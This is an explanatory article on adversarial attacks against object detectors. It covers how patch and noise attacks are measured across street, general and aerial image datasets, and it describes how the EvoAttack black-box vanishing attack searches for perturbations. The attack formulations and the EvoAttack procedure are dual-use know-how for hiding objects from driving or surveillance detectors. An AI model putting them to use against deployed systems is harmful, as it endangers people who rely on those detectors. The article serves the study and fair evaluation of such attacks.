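# Whether adversarial attacks on object detectors carry over between street scenes, general photographs and aerial images

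## Object detectors, attacks on them, and three kinds of image

An object detector is a computer model that draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a label, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and camera drones rely on these models. An adversarial attack changes the image, or something in the scene, so that the detector misses or mislabels what is there. The change, called a perturbation, may be faint noise spread over the whole image or a visible pattern in one place. Such a pattern is called an adversarial patch, and an attacker can print it and stick it on an object.

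Researchers test most such attacks on one or two collections of images, and some then write that the attack does not depend on the dataset. But an attack that hides every car in a dashboard-camera photograph from a detector may not hide the cars in a drone image, which are smaller, more numerous and seen from above rather than from street level. The detector used on drone images has probably also been trained on different pictures.

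Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) addressed part of this question in *EVD4UAV*. Earlier drone collections mostly showed vehicles from the side, with blurred roofs, so they were poorly suited to testing patches on roofs. The team flew a small drone over roads, car parks and residential streets in California and Ohio, and labelled 90,886 vehicles in 6,284 images taken from 50, 70 and 90 metres. The images from 50 metres contain about 11 vehicles each, and those from 90 metres contain more than 20. Patches pasted digitally onto the middle of every roof hid vehicles from well-known detectors, but no attack method worked reliably at every height.

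### From pixels to boxes and scores

A colour image reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the notation of Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, the output is a list of boxes of the form

b = (x_min, y_min, x_max, y_max, ℓ, c),

with four coordinates, a class label ℓ and a confidence c between 0 and 1.

In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide detectors into one-stage models such as YOLO, which predict boxes and labels directly from the image, and two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions likely to contain an object and then classify and refine them. Many models also compute an objectness score, the estimated probability that a box contains any object. Most detectors produce several overlapping boxes for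 the same object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and discards others of the same class that overlap it too much.

The detector reports a box only if its confidence c is above a threshold γ. Raising γ reduces false boxes but causes the detector to miss more objects. With γ at 0.5, an attacker can hide a car scored at 0.55 by lowering its score by 0.05, but has to lower the score of a car at 0.95 by 0.45. The same attack will therefore hide more cars if the experimenter sets γ higher.

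To score a detector, one compares its boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, B) = area of A ∩ B ÷ area of A ∪ B.

If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together, so their IoU is 0.67. A detection is correct (a true positive) if its label matches and its IoU with the hand-drawn box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Any other reported box is a false positive, and an object without a correct box is a false negative. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

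Both numbers depend on γ. Average precision removes that dependence by sweeping γ from 0 to 1 and averaging the precision across levels of recall. Ding, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Object Detection in Aerial Images*, compute mean average precision (mAP) as the mean of this figure over all classes. Nguyen and colleagues, however, reserve "mAP" for an average over several IoU thresholds, and the benchmarks COCO and VisDrone average over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95, as well as over classes. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge*, report that the best entry in VisDrone's 2020 contest scored 34.57% on the ten-threshold average and 58.21% at a threshold of 0.5 alone. Attack papers often report damage as a fall in mAP, so readers have to check which average each paper uses before comparing results.

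### What an attacker tries to do

Nguyen and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for the best perturbation δ:

δ* = arg min L_adv(x + δ, y; Θ), subject to d(x + δ, x) < ε.

Here x is the clean image, y the true boxes and labels, and Θ the detector's weights. The attacker writes the loss L_adv so that it becomes small when the detector errs in the way the attacker wants, and ε caps the size of the change. The aim of the attack decides what goes into the loss:

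- A vanishing attack pushes down the objectness or class confidence of candidate boxes until they fall below γ and the detector no longer reports the object.
- A mislabelling attack leaves a box in place and raises the score of a wrong label.
- A fabrication attack raises scores where there is nothing, so that the detector reports objects that do not exist. Some attackers do this to flood non-maximum suppression with boxes and slow the system down.

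*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) treats vanishing as the most serious of these. It gives the example of a self-driving car, which can still brake if it mistakes an oncoming car for a pedestrian but not if it detects nothing.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's weights and gradients and can calculate how to change each pixel to lower the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, but can submit images repeatedly and observe how the boxes and scores change. The attacker can also make the perturbation on one or more substitute detectors and hope that the target has the same weaknesses.

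Attackers usually measure whole-image noise with a norm. Write δ_i for the change to the i-th value in the image. The three common norms are:

- L0, the number of pixels changed: ‖δ‖₀ = number of pixels where δ ≠ 0
- L2, the Euclidean length of the change: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²)
- L-infinity, the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|

Different norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. In a colour image of 416 by 416 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white gives an L0 of 1, an L2 of 1.73 and an L-infinity of 1, the highest possible. Brightening every value by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, gives an L0 of 173,056, an L2 of 2.83 and an L-infinity of 0.004. Calling one perturbation smaller than another therefore means little without stating the norm and, for L0 and L2, the image size.

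A patch works under a different constraint. The attacker may change the pixels in one region as much as they like and may not touch the rest. With a mask m that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and patch content p, the attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The natural measure here is area, as a share of the image or of the object. Sun and colleagues, for example, kept their patch below 40% of the average vehicle's area at each altitude. The patch need not lie on its victim. Xiang and Mittal cite attacks that hid objects some distance away, and one that did damage with a square of 20 by 20 pixels in the corner of the image. If the attacker means to print the patch, they usually optimise it over many random changes of lighting and viewing angle, so that it survives being photographed.

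Besides the fall in mAP, papers report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. This rate depends on whether success is counted by object or by image. Nguyen and colleagues describe a "fooling ratio" that counts images, and for one vanishing attack in their survey, an image counts as a success only when every box in it is gone. An attack that hides 45 of 50 cars in a drone photograph has a 90% success rate by object, but the photograph counts as a failure under that rule.

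### The collections of images

Attack researchers have mostly worked with general photographs. PASCAL VOC and COCO are the common test collections in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues. VOC grew out of a yearly contest that ran from 2005 to 2012. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) found that searching the photo site Flickr for "dog" returned large dogs in the middle of the frame, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" to get cluttered everyday scenes. They counted 7.7 objects per image in COCO, against 2.3 in VOC.

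KITTI is a collection of driving images taken by cameras mounted on a car. Xiang and Mittal used its 7,481 labelled images and merged the classes into car, pedestrian and cyclist. The Waymo Open Dataset, from the self-driving company Waymo, is another driving collection. VisDrone is the main drone collection. Zhu and colleagues made it by flying several models of drone over 14 Chinese cities at varying heights and angles.

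The remaining collections consist of images taken from aircraft and satellites. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) labels over a million objects in satellite images where each pixel covers 0.3 metres of ground. COWC contains only cars. DOTA's images come from Google Earth, other satellites and aircraft, and DIOR's come from Google Earth alone. According to *DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017), such images are a separate problem for detectors because a car or ship seen from above may point in any direction, whereas gravity keeps objects upright in ordinary photographs. Objects also crowd together in harbours and car parks, and their sizes vary greatly, both between sensors and within one class.

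Most of the table's figures come from Ding and colleagues. Image sizes for VOC, COCO, KITTI and VisDrone come from Zhu and colleagues, as does KITTI's count of objects per image, which is for its video-tracking frames. VisDrone's total of 542,000 objects is from *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022), its share of small objects from *HDMamba-YOLO* (2026), and DIOR's ground resolution from *RS-TinyNet* (2025). The pixel lengths for cars are a car length of 4.5 metres divided by the ground resolution.

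| Collection | Kind of image | Images | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Objects per image | Object size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | general | 21,503 | 20 | 469 × 387 | 2.4 | 14% are 10–50 pixels high |
| COCO (2014) | general | 123,287 | 80 | up to 640 × 640 | 7.2 | 43% are 10–50 pixels high |
| KITTI | driving | 7,481 | 3 (merged) | up to 1392 × 512 | about 5 | 44.6% cover under 0.6% of the image |
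| VisDrone | drone | 10,209 | 10 | up to 2000 × 1500 | 53 | 60% are under 32 pixels a side |
| COWC | aircraft | 53 | 1 | 2,000–19,000 wide | 617 | centre points only, no boxes |
| xView | satellite | 1,413 | 60 | about 3,000 wide | about 700 | a car is 15 pixels long |
| DOTA-v1.0 | aircraft and satellite | 2,806 | 15 | 800–13,000 wide | 67 | 57% are 10–50 pixels high |
| DOTA-v2.0 | aircraft and satellite | 11,268 | 18 | 800–20,000 wide | 159 | 77% are 10–50 pixels high |
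| DIOR | satellite | 23,463 | 20 | 800 × 800 | 8 | a car is at most 9 pixels long |

Some published figures for these collections contain mistakes. Ding and colleagues list 54,200 objects for VisDrone, but that is the average per class, a tenth of the total. Zhu and colleagues list 32,700 images for COWC, but that is the number of cars. For xView, *cofga* (2021) gives 1,127 images of about 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, while Ding and colleagues list 1,413 smaller ones.

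The very high counts per image overstate how crowded a detector's input is, because researchers rarely feed it a whole satellite image. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) cuts xView into chips of 512 by 512 pixels. Spread evenly, xView's million objects come to between 15 and 20 per chip, depending on which image count and size one uses. That is two or three times COCO's density, far short of a hundred times. Ding and colleagues likewise cut DOTA into overlapping squares of 1,024 pixels, but its objects are unevenly spread, and one square can still hold as many as 1,000. VisDrone is more consistently dense, with more than 20 objects in 82.4% of its training images, according to *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection Challenges* (2021).

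### Small objects outside aerial images

Many objects in ground-level images are small, so object size does not neatly separate these images from aerial ones. Xiang and Mittal compared object sizes with a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of an image resized to 416 by 416. The share of objects smaller than this patch is 15.2% in VOC, 44.5% in COCO (the standard general collection) and 44.6% in KITTI (a standard driving collection). For a square of 64 by 64 pixels, the shares rise to more than 36.5%, 66.3% and 75.9%.

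Other driving datasets also contain many small objects. SODA-D is a collection of traffic scenes chosen for theirs, and *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026) lists 278,433 small objects in its 24,828 images. *Scale Match for Tiny Person Detection* (2019) compares COCO with CityPersons, a collection of pedestrians in street scenes. The mean object size in pixels is similar, at 99.5 in COCO and 79.8 in CityPersons. But the average COCO object has a side 19% as long as the image's, compared with 5.5% for the average CityPersons pedestrian.

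Not all aerial collections are full of tiny objects. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, only 15% of the objects in NWPU VHR-10, an older aerial collection, are between 10 and 50 pixels high, almost the same share as in VOC. In the Munich vehicle collection DLR 3K, the share is 93%. DIOR averages 8 objects per image, about as many as COCO.

Part of the variation comes from labelling. DOTA-v1.0 and DOTA-v1.5 contain the same 2,806 images, but for v1.5 the annotators also labelled objects smaller than 10 pixels and added one rare class. The number of labelled objects rose from 188,282 to 402,089, and the share of small ones from 57% to 79%. An attack study that switched versions would therefore test the same images against different labels.

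The proportion of objects that count as small also depends on the measure. In COCO, about 30% of training objects are small if the limit is an area under 1,024 pixels, 43% if it is a height of 10 to 50 pixels, and 44.5% by Xiang and Mittal's measure, the share of the image an object covers. This last measure makes the size gap with drone images look largest. An object of 32 by 32 pixels covers 0.03% of a full-size VisDrone image of 2000 by 1500, about a twentieth of Xiang and Mittal's cut-off, and 60% of VisDrone's training objects are smaller than 32 pixels a side. If the same image is cut into chips of 512 pixels, the object covers 0.4% of a chip, which would be unremarkable in COCO. The figures for COCO and KITTI therefore show that small objects are common outside aerial data, but not that they are as small as those in aerial images. How large the difference is depends on whether the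 researchers shrank the images or cut them up. Viewpoint, orientation and crowding distinguish the kinds of image more reliably than object size does.

### Three questions inside the word "transfer"

Saying that the dashcam attack "transfers" to drone photographs could mean at least three things. The attacker might run the same procedure on drone photographs to make a new perturbation. They might add an existing perturbation, such as a patch made from street scenes, to drone photographs. Or they might make a perturbation using a detector trained on street scenes, then use it against a detector trained on drone photographs.

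The technical meaning is narrower. Nguyen and colleagues define transferability as computing a perturbation on one image and one model, then applying it to another image or another model. They list five kinds of transfer: to a different image, to a different resolution, or to a detector with different training data, a different backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) or a different algorithm. The list does not include re-running an attack from scratch, because that reuses only the method and not the perturbation.

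Re-running an attack on new images is still the most common basis for saying that it works "across datasets". Success shows an attacker that the method is not tuned to one set of images, but the attacker has to repeat the full computation. Among the attacks whose speed Nguyen and colleagues review, some need at most 0.05 seconds per image and others from one minute to more than ten. A re-run also tends to change both the images and the detector. When Xiang and Mittal moved from COCO to VOC and KITTI, they retrained their detectors on each new collection, which is normal practice. If an attack then does better on one collection than on another, the images, the detector or both may be responsible.

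Reusing a finished perturbation on new images is a harder test than re-running the attack. Many attacks compute separate noise for each image, and that noise need not work on any other. Such an attack could succeed on every image in every collection when re-run, yet fail completely when its noise is reused. Other attackers aim for a universal perturbation, a single pattern for any image. Nguyen and colleagues observe that attackers typically learn this pattern from images similar to the test images. If a universal patch works on unseen street scenes, we therefore know that it carries over to other street scenes, but its effect on roofs seen from 90 metres still has to be measured.

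Changing the detector's training data adds another difficulty, because it affects accuracy even without an attack. Lin and colleagues trained the same pre-deep-learning detector once on VOC and once on COCO. The VOC version had an average precision of 29.6% on VOC and 16.9% on COCO, while the COCO version had 26.8% on VOC and 19.1% on COCO. The datasets' class lists also differ. COCO and VisDrone both have a class for cars, but DOTA has only "small vehicle" and "large vehicle", so a patch built to lower the score for "car" has no exact equivalent to target in DOTA.

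An attack may also carry over between two detectors because they share earlier training. Xiang and Mittal's VOC and KITTI detectors started from models already trained on COCO, and Ding and colleagues note that most detectors for rotated boxes in aerial images also start from models trained on large collections of ordinary photographs. Two detectors described as trained on different data may therefore have most of their training in common.

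## How object size, object count and image size change the measured result

An attack may hide every object in 90% of street scenes but only 36% of drone images without being any weaker on the drone images. Drone images contain more objects, smaller objects and more pixels, and each of these differences can change a score by itself. The worked examples here use invented attacks to illustrate how far scoring alone can shift a result.

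### Success by object and success by image

Suppose a vanishing attack hides each object with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that it hides all n objects in an image is 0.98ⁿ:

- with 5 objects, 0.98⁵ = 0.90
- with 50 objects, 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

The attack hides 98% of objects in both cases. To hide every object in 90% of the crowded images as well, it would have to hide each object with probability 0.998, missing one object in 475 instead of one in 50. *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues, 2024) measures success by image, counting an attack as successful when the detector reports nothing in the image with a confidence above 0.9.

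Other rules make crowded images look fragile rather than robust. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) counts an image as a success if it shows at least one of the intended effects, such as a hidden object. Under that rule, a weak attack that hides each object independently with probability 0.05 succeeds on 23% of images with 5 objects and 92% of images with 50.

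The assumption that objects in the same image are independent is doubtful. A detector usually processes the whole image in one pass, so a single disturbance can affect many objects at once. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a patch in the top-left corner of KITTI driving images, where it almost never touched a car. Average precision for cars still fell from 59.0% to 31.8%. Objects in one image also share its lighting, blur and camera height.

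If objects do not survive the attack independently of one another, the share of images cleared depends on how the survivors are distributed. If the 2% of objects that survive are concentrated in as few images as possible, the attack clears 98% of images, however crowded they are. If the survivors are spread as thinly as possible, the attack clears 90% of images with 5 objects each but none with 50, because every 50-object image keeps one. A per-image rate on crowded images is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the per-object rate.

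Even a per-object rate depends on how it is averaged. If an attack hides all 5 objects in one image and 25 of the 50 in another, pooling the objects gives 30 out of 55, or 55%. Averaging the two images' shares gives 75%, and counting the images in which every object is hidden gives 50%. *Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) averages the shares, which gives a sparse image as much weight as a crowded one, whereas pooling gives crowded images more weight.

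The choice of what to count can change how classes rank. Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked five COCO classes with universal noise and ranked them by resilience as the noise was optimised. Stop signs came second when they counted images with any surviving detection, but fourth when they counted surviving detections per image. One likely reason is that few photographs contain more than one or two stop signs, so the second count is low even before the attack.

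### The size of whole-image noise

Now let an attacker change every value in a colour image by 8/255. The L-infinity norm is 0.031 whatever the size of the image, but the L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values:

‖δ‖₂ = (8/255) × √(3 × width × height).

The L2 norm is about 30 for a 640 by 480 pixel image and about 78 for a 1920 by 1080 drone image. Someone comparing only L2 norms would conclude that the drone image needed 2.6 times as much noise.

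Dividing L2 by the square root of the number of values removes the effect of image size. This gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change per value, which is 8/255 for both images. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) explains in a proof that enlarging an image and its noise b times in each direction multiplies the L2 norm of the noise by b, although the picture is the same.

Dividing the L2 norm by the number of pixels, rather than by its square root, overcorrects for image size. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran an attack called TOG with the same L-infinity limit of 0.031 on detectors with different input sizes. They divided L2 by the pixel count and got 0.00012 at 300 by 300 pixels and 0.000058 at 600 by 600, which makes the noise look half as strong on the larger input. Converted to RMS changes, the two figures are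 nearly the same, at 0.021 and 0.020.

Measuring noise by RMS may still not make results fully comparable across image sizes. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and attacked image classifiers at each size. Attacks on larger images needed a smaller mean squared change to reach a given success rate. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) found no such effect, but it tested a linear classifier on handwritten digits enlarged from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which adds no detail. Neither paper tested detectors. If the newer result holds for them, an attack could need less noise per value on a large drone image just because the image is large.

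### Noise measured against the object

Many attacks change pixels only on or near the objects, so the object's size also matters. A car might cover 160 by 200 pixels in a 640 by 480 street photograph but 20 by 20 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 drone image.

| What the attack changes | Car | Pixels changed | Share of the box | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of the box | 160 × 200 | 3,200 | 10% | 1.04% |
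| a tenth of the box | 20 × 20 | 40 | 10% | 0.002% |
| 400 pixels | 160 × 200 | 400 | 1.25% | 0.13% |
| 400 pixels | 20 × 20 | 400 | 100% | 0.02% |

Changing a tenth of the box alters 80 times fewer pixels on the small car in the drone image than on the larger car, and a 540 times smaller share of the image. A 400-pixel change is the same size on both cars by pixel count, but almost seven times smaller on the drone image by share of the image. Only the share of the box shows that this change overwrites the whole car in the drone image.

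McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues use this normalisation while their attack searches for a perturbation. They divide the number of changed pixels by the number inside the boxes that the detector found on the clean image. However, they report their results on COCO and KITTI as plain L0 and L2 norms. These norms work well for their purpose, which was to compare two attacks on the same images, but not for comparing COCO with KITTI. Boxes also overlap in crowded images, so one should count a shared pixel only once.

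Small objects are also more likely to count as missed when the predicted box is slightly out of place. In *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out that the same shift lowers IoU much more for small boxes. Moving a box four pixels horizontally and four vertically leaves an IoU of 0.65 for an object of 36 by 36 pixels and 0.06 for one of 6 by 6. For the two cars above, the same shift leaves 0.91 and 0.47. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the small car counts as missed although the detector has drawn a box over most of it. An attack that only shifts boxes slightly will therefore appear to stop the detector from finding small objects but not large ones.

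### Patches that are too large or too small

Saha et al. and Pavlitskaya et al. both used patches of 100 by 100 pixels on inputs of 416 by 416. A patch that size would cover 31% of the large car. It has 25 times the area of the small car, so it would hide that car whatever pattern it carried.

One remedy is to scale the patch to the object, but a scaled patch may have too few pixels to carry its pattern. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, optimise a patch of 160 by 160 pixels and then resize it to half the shorter side of each person's box. By that rule, the large car would get a patch of 80 by 80 pixels and the small one a patch of 10 by 10, in which each pixel would stand in for 256 pixels of the original. Pavlitskaya and colleagues, testing on eight images, never got above 50% success with patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels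 and exceeded 90% at 100 by 100. Their patches had to suppress every object in the image, so those limits may not apply to a patch on a single car, but success clearly rose with patch size.

Comparing an adversarial patch with a plain patch of the same size and position shows how much of the damage comes from simply covering part of the object. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues made this comparison for aeroplanes in DOTA in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020). Their large patch was a fifth of the bounding box's width and height, and their small patch was a tenth. They used the detector's output on the clean images as the ground truth, so average precision without a patch was 100%.

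| Patch | Random noise | Trained pattern | Fall due to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 52.3% | 5.6% | 46.7 points |
| Small | 94.0% | 37.8% | 56.2 points |

The large patch does more total damage, but about half of that damage comes from covering 4% of the box with noise. The pattern itself contributes more in the small patch. Pavlitskaya and colleagues use a white patch as their control, and Liang and colleagues use a grey one.

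### Clean accuracy limits the fall in mAP

A detector that scores 35% mAP on clean images cannot lose more than 35 points. Detectors score lower on drone images than on most general photographs, so the largest possible fall is smaller. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) reports 32% to 41% mAP on VisDrone, averaged over ten IoU thresholds, for small and medium versions of current YOLO detectors. The table compares absolute and relative falls in two experiments by Chow and colleagues and in two invented examples.

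| Case | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG on VOC (measured) | 83.43 | 0.56 | 82.87 points | 99% |
| TOG on COCO (measured) | 54.16 | 3.52 | 50.64 points | 94% |
| General photographs (invented) | 54 | 20 | 34 points | 63% |
| Drone images (invented) | 35 | 7 | 28 points | 80% |

In the measured pair, the same attack on the same detector design lowers the score by 32 points less on COCO, but the relative fall is only slightly smaller. In the invented pair, the collection with the larger absolute fall has the smaller relative fall. The relative fall is usually the better guide to what the attack did, but it is unstable when the clean score is very low, since a drop from 4 to 3 is a fall of 25%. It also doesn't show how good the detector was. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which tests detectors on snow, fog and other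 ordinary corruption, calls for reporting the clean score, the corrupted score and their ratio together, and attack papers could do the same.

*Attack Anything* (2024) uses "attack success rate" to mean the relative fall in mAP or in detection rate, so an 80% rate does not mean that the attack hid 80% of the objects.

The fall in mAP can also overstate or miss a vanishing attack. A patch that provokes many confident false boxes lowers mAP even if every real object keeps its box, so Saha and colleagues removed false boxes at the patch before scoring. Average precision depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their level. If the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes, an attack that halved every score would leave average precision unchanged, even though a detector with a reporting threshold of 0.5 would no longer report anything.

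### Objects the detector had already missed

Some measures of attack success include objects that the detector would have missed without the attack. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, defines the disappearance rate as the percentage of objects that the detector misses completely after the perturbation. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which presents an attack on detectors for radar images, likewise divides missed objects by all labelled objects.

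Let r be the detector's recall on clean images and s the share of the found objects that the attack hides. If the attack exposes no new objects, the share missing afterwards is

missing = 1 − r(1 − s).

If an attack hides half of the objects a detector finds, the detector misses 55% of all objects when its clean recall is 0.9 and 75% when it is 0.5. Even if the attack had no effect, the detector would miss 10% and 50%. Readers can correct for this if the paper gives recall before and after the attack, because the share of detected objects that the attack hides is s = 1 − (recall under attack ÷ clean recall).

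Teli and Oh argue that detection failures that occurred before an attack should not count as successes for it. They therefore keep only images in which the detector finds at least one object of the target class. This removes every earlier miss from images with a single object, but almost none from a drone image with 50 cars. A detector with a recall of 0.5 will nearly always find at least one of the 50 cars, so the image stays in the test with about 25 cars that the detector had already missed.

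Chow and colleagues count vanishing only among the objects that the detector reported on the clean image, which leaves out objects it had already missed. However, they take these objects from the detector's own output, so a false alarm that disappears also counts as a success. Matching the clean detections to the hand-drawn boxes first would exclude false alarms.

Liang and colleagues count only images in which the model still locates the person under a grey patch. This separates the pattern's effect from the effect of covering the person and from misses that would have happened anyway, but it leaves a smaller and probably easier set of images. On driving images from the Waymo collection, one of their models, InternVL3-2B, located the person under the grey patch in only 305 of 999 images, so a success rate on those 305 describes the cases that the model handles well. In aerial data, the objects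 that pass the filter will also tend to be the larger and clearer ones. Papers that report a filtered rate should therefore report clean recall as well.

### Resizing and tiling

Many detectors take inputs much smaller than an aerial image, so the software shrinks the image or cuts it into tiles. If the attacker perturbed the original image, shrinking or tiling it also changes the perturbation.

Resizing a 1920 by 1080 image to a width of 640 shrinks the 20-pixel car to under 7 pixels and its 10-pixel patch to about 3. If each new pixel is the average of nine old ones, noise that varies randomly from pixel to pixel drops to a third of its strength, from 8/255 to under 3/255, while smooth noise weakens less.

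Chow and colleagues measured how resizing affects an attack on Faster R-CNN. TOG noise made at 600 by 600 pixels reduced mAP to 2.64 at that size. Shrinking the attacked images to 300 by 300 removed most of the damage, with an mAP of 50.15 against 65.33 for clean images at that size. Enlarging them to 800 by 800 left mAP at only 3.86. Noise added directly to the detector's input, after resizing, isn't weakened in this way. Two papers can therefore report the same noise limit but test very different attacks if one adds the noise before resizing and the other adds it after.

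Changing an image's proportions can also affect the measured result. Resizing a KITTI frame from 1392 by 512 pixels to 416 by 416 turns an 80 by 80 pixel patch into a strip about 24 pixels wide and 65 high. Saha and colleagues avoided this by cropping a square from the middle of each frame, while Chow and colleagues padded their images.

Tiling, by contrast, can enlarge small objects. *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection* (2022) popularised the method, which runs the detector on overlapping slices and merges the boxes. In one set-up by Becker and colleagues, tiles of 512 pixels from VisDrone are enlarged to 1,024, so a 20-pixel car reaches the detector at 40 pixels. That is six times its width in the shrunken image above. Tiling affects an attack in several other ways:

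- **Position.** The patch lands at a different place in each tile. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that a patch trained at one fixed position had a success rate of 95% there and about 18% after a shift of a single pixel. Training at random positions gave about 72%.
- **Reach.** A patch in the corner of the image can influence only the tiles that contain it, because the detector processes each tile separately.
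- **Repeated looks.** A car where two tiles overlap gets two chances of detection, and a third if the software also runs the whole image. An attack that hides it with probability 0.9 each time, independently, hides it from all three passes with probability 0.73.
- **Seams.** A tile border can cut through an object or its patch, and the detector may miss the fragment or report it as a separate object with no attack at all.

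Tiling also changes the measured result, because each tile counts as an image. If the 50 objects from the first example are split into ten tiles of five, the attack clears 90% of tiles but 36% of whole images, even though the detections are the same.

Input size and slicing also change how far mAP can fall, because an attack can't reduce it by more than the clean score. For YOLOv10s on VisDrone, Becker and colleagues report a clean mAP of 33.7 at an input size of 1,280 pixels, 38.5 when trained and run at 2,048, and 31.5 with standard slicing. The largest possible drop therefore differs by seven points between the last two settings.

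### Fairer forms of each measure

| Measure | What it hides between kinds of image | Fairer form |
|---|---|---|
| Images with every object hidden | Falls as objects per image rise | Per-object rate, with the number of objects per image |
| Images with at least one effect | Rises as objects per image rise | Per-object rate, with the number of objects per image |
| Per-object rate, pooled | Crowded images dominate | Pooled rate and the average of each image's share |
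| Share of all labelled objects missed | Includes objects missed before the attack | Share of correctly detected objects that vanish, with clean recall |
| Absolute fall in mAP | Cannot exceed the clean score | Clean score, attacked score, absolute fall and relative fall |
| L0 (pixels changed) | Depends on object size and number | Share of the pixels inside the boxes, counting overlaps once |
| L2 | Grows with the square root of image size | RMS change per value, measured at the detector's input |
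| L-infinity | Ignores how many values changed and what resizing does to them | L-infinity with RMS change, before and after resizing |
| Patch of fixed pixel size | May simply cover small objects | Share of the object covered, with a plain patch as control |
| Patch scaled to the object | May have too few pixels for its pattern | Share of the object covered and patch size in pixels at the detector's input |

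## Running the same attack afresh on each dataset

Chan and Cheng ran their attack, EvoAttack, afresh on each dataset to argue that it does not depend on the dataset. Their 2022 conference paper used COCO and driving images from Waymo to illustrate that attacks of this type are "not model or dataset-dependent". The abstract of the journal version, *Evoattack* (2025), adds a third detector and aerial images and calls the attack "model- and data-agnostic".

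Those words could mean only that the procedure runs on other images without redesign, which a successful re-run is enough to establish. They could also mean, more strongly, that the attack succeeds about as often and needs about as much noise on every dataset. Showing that requires measuring the success rate and the amount of noise on each one.

### How EvoAttack searches for a perturbation

EvoAttack is a black-box vanishing attack, so it works only from the detector's boxes and scores. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds new candidates by mixing and mutating the best old ones. The candidates are altered copies of one image, 16 at a time, and each generation runs roughly like this:

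1. The detector processes every copy, and the algorithm adds up the confidence scores of the objects reported: F(x′) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k. A lower total is better. An object drops out of the sum once its score falls below the reporting threshold, which was 0.7 in the 2022 paper.
2. The algorithm ranks the copies by this total and combines good ones into new copies.
3. It mutates the new copies by changing n pixels for each object, always inside the boxes that the detector drew in the previous generation. Each colour value of a chosen pixel changes by 0.025 to 0.05, or about 6 to 13 steps out of 255.
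4. It stops when the detector reports nothing in one of the copies, and gives up after 2,000 generations.

Keeping the changes inside the boxes avoids wasting noise on the background. When Chan and Cheng compared EvoAttack with a random search that ignored the boxes, the random search changed more pixels than the boxes contained.

The number n follows a schedule. It starts very low, so that an easily fooled detector receives little noise, and grows as the search drags on. Let g be the generation, N the number of pixels in the object's box and P a mutation rate. Then

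n = max(g/α, 1) while g ≤ β,

n = N × P × (g/β) once g > β.

In the first phase, the pixel count rises by one every α generations, regardless of the object's size. In the second, the count is a share of the box that grows with g. Chan and Cheng describe the second phase as a more aggressive search for images that are hard to attack.

### Thirty COCO images and thirty Waymo images

The first experiment used 30 random COCO images and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector. Chan and Cheng compared their schedule with the traditional approach, in which every pixel in a box has the same fixed chance of mutating. The schedule cut the average number of changed pixels by 31% and the average L2 norm by 21%. Nearly all of that reduction came from the 20 easy images, which the search solved before generation β. On those, the schedule changed 82% fewer pixels.

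They then attacked Faster R-CNN with the same 30 images. EvoAttack again pushed every detected object below the threshold, but it needed almost twice as many changed pixels and almost twice the L2 norm. Only 6 of the 30 images were now easy. The 2022 paper takes this as evidence that the attack is model-agnostic, and it did succeed on both detectors. But the amount of noise it needed depended heavily on the model, and the paper concludes that Faster R-CNN is the more robust of the two.

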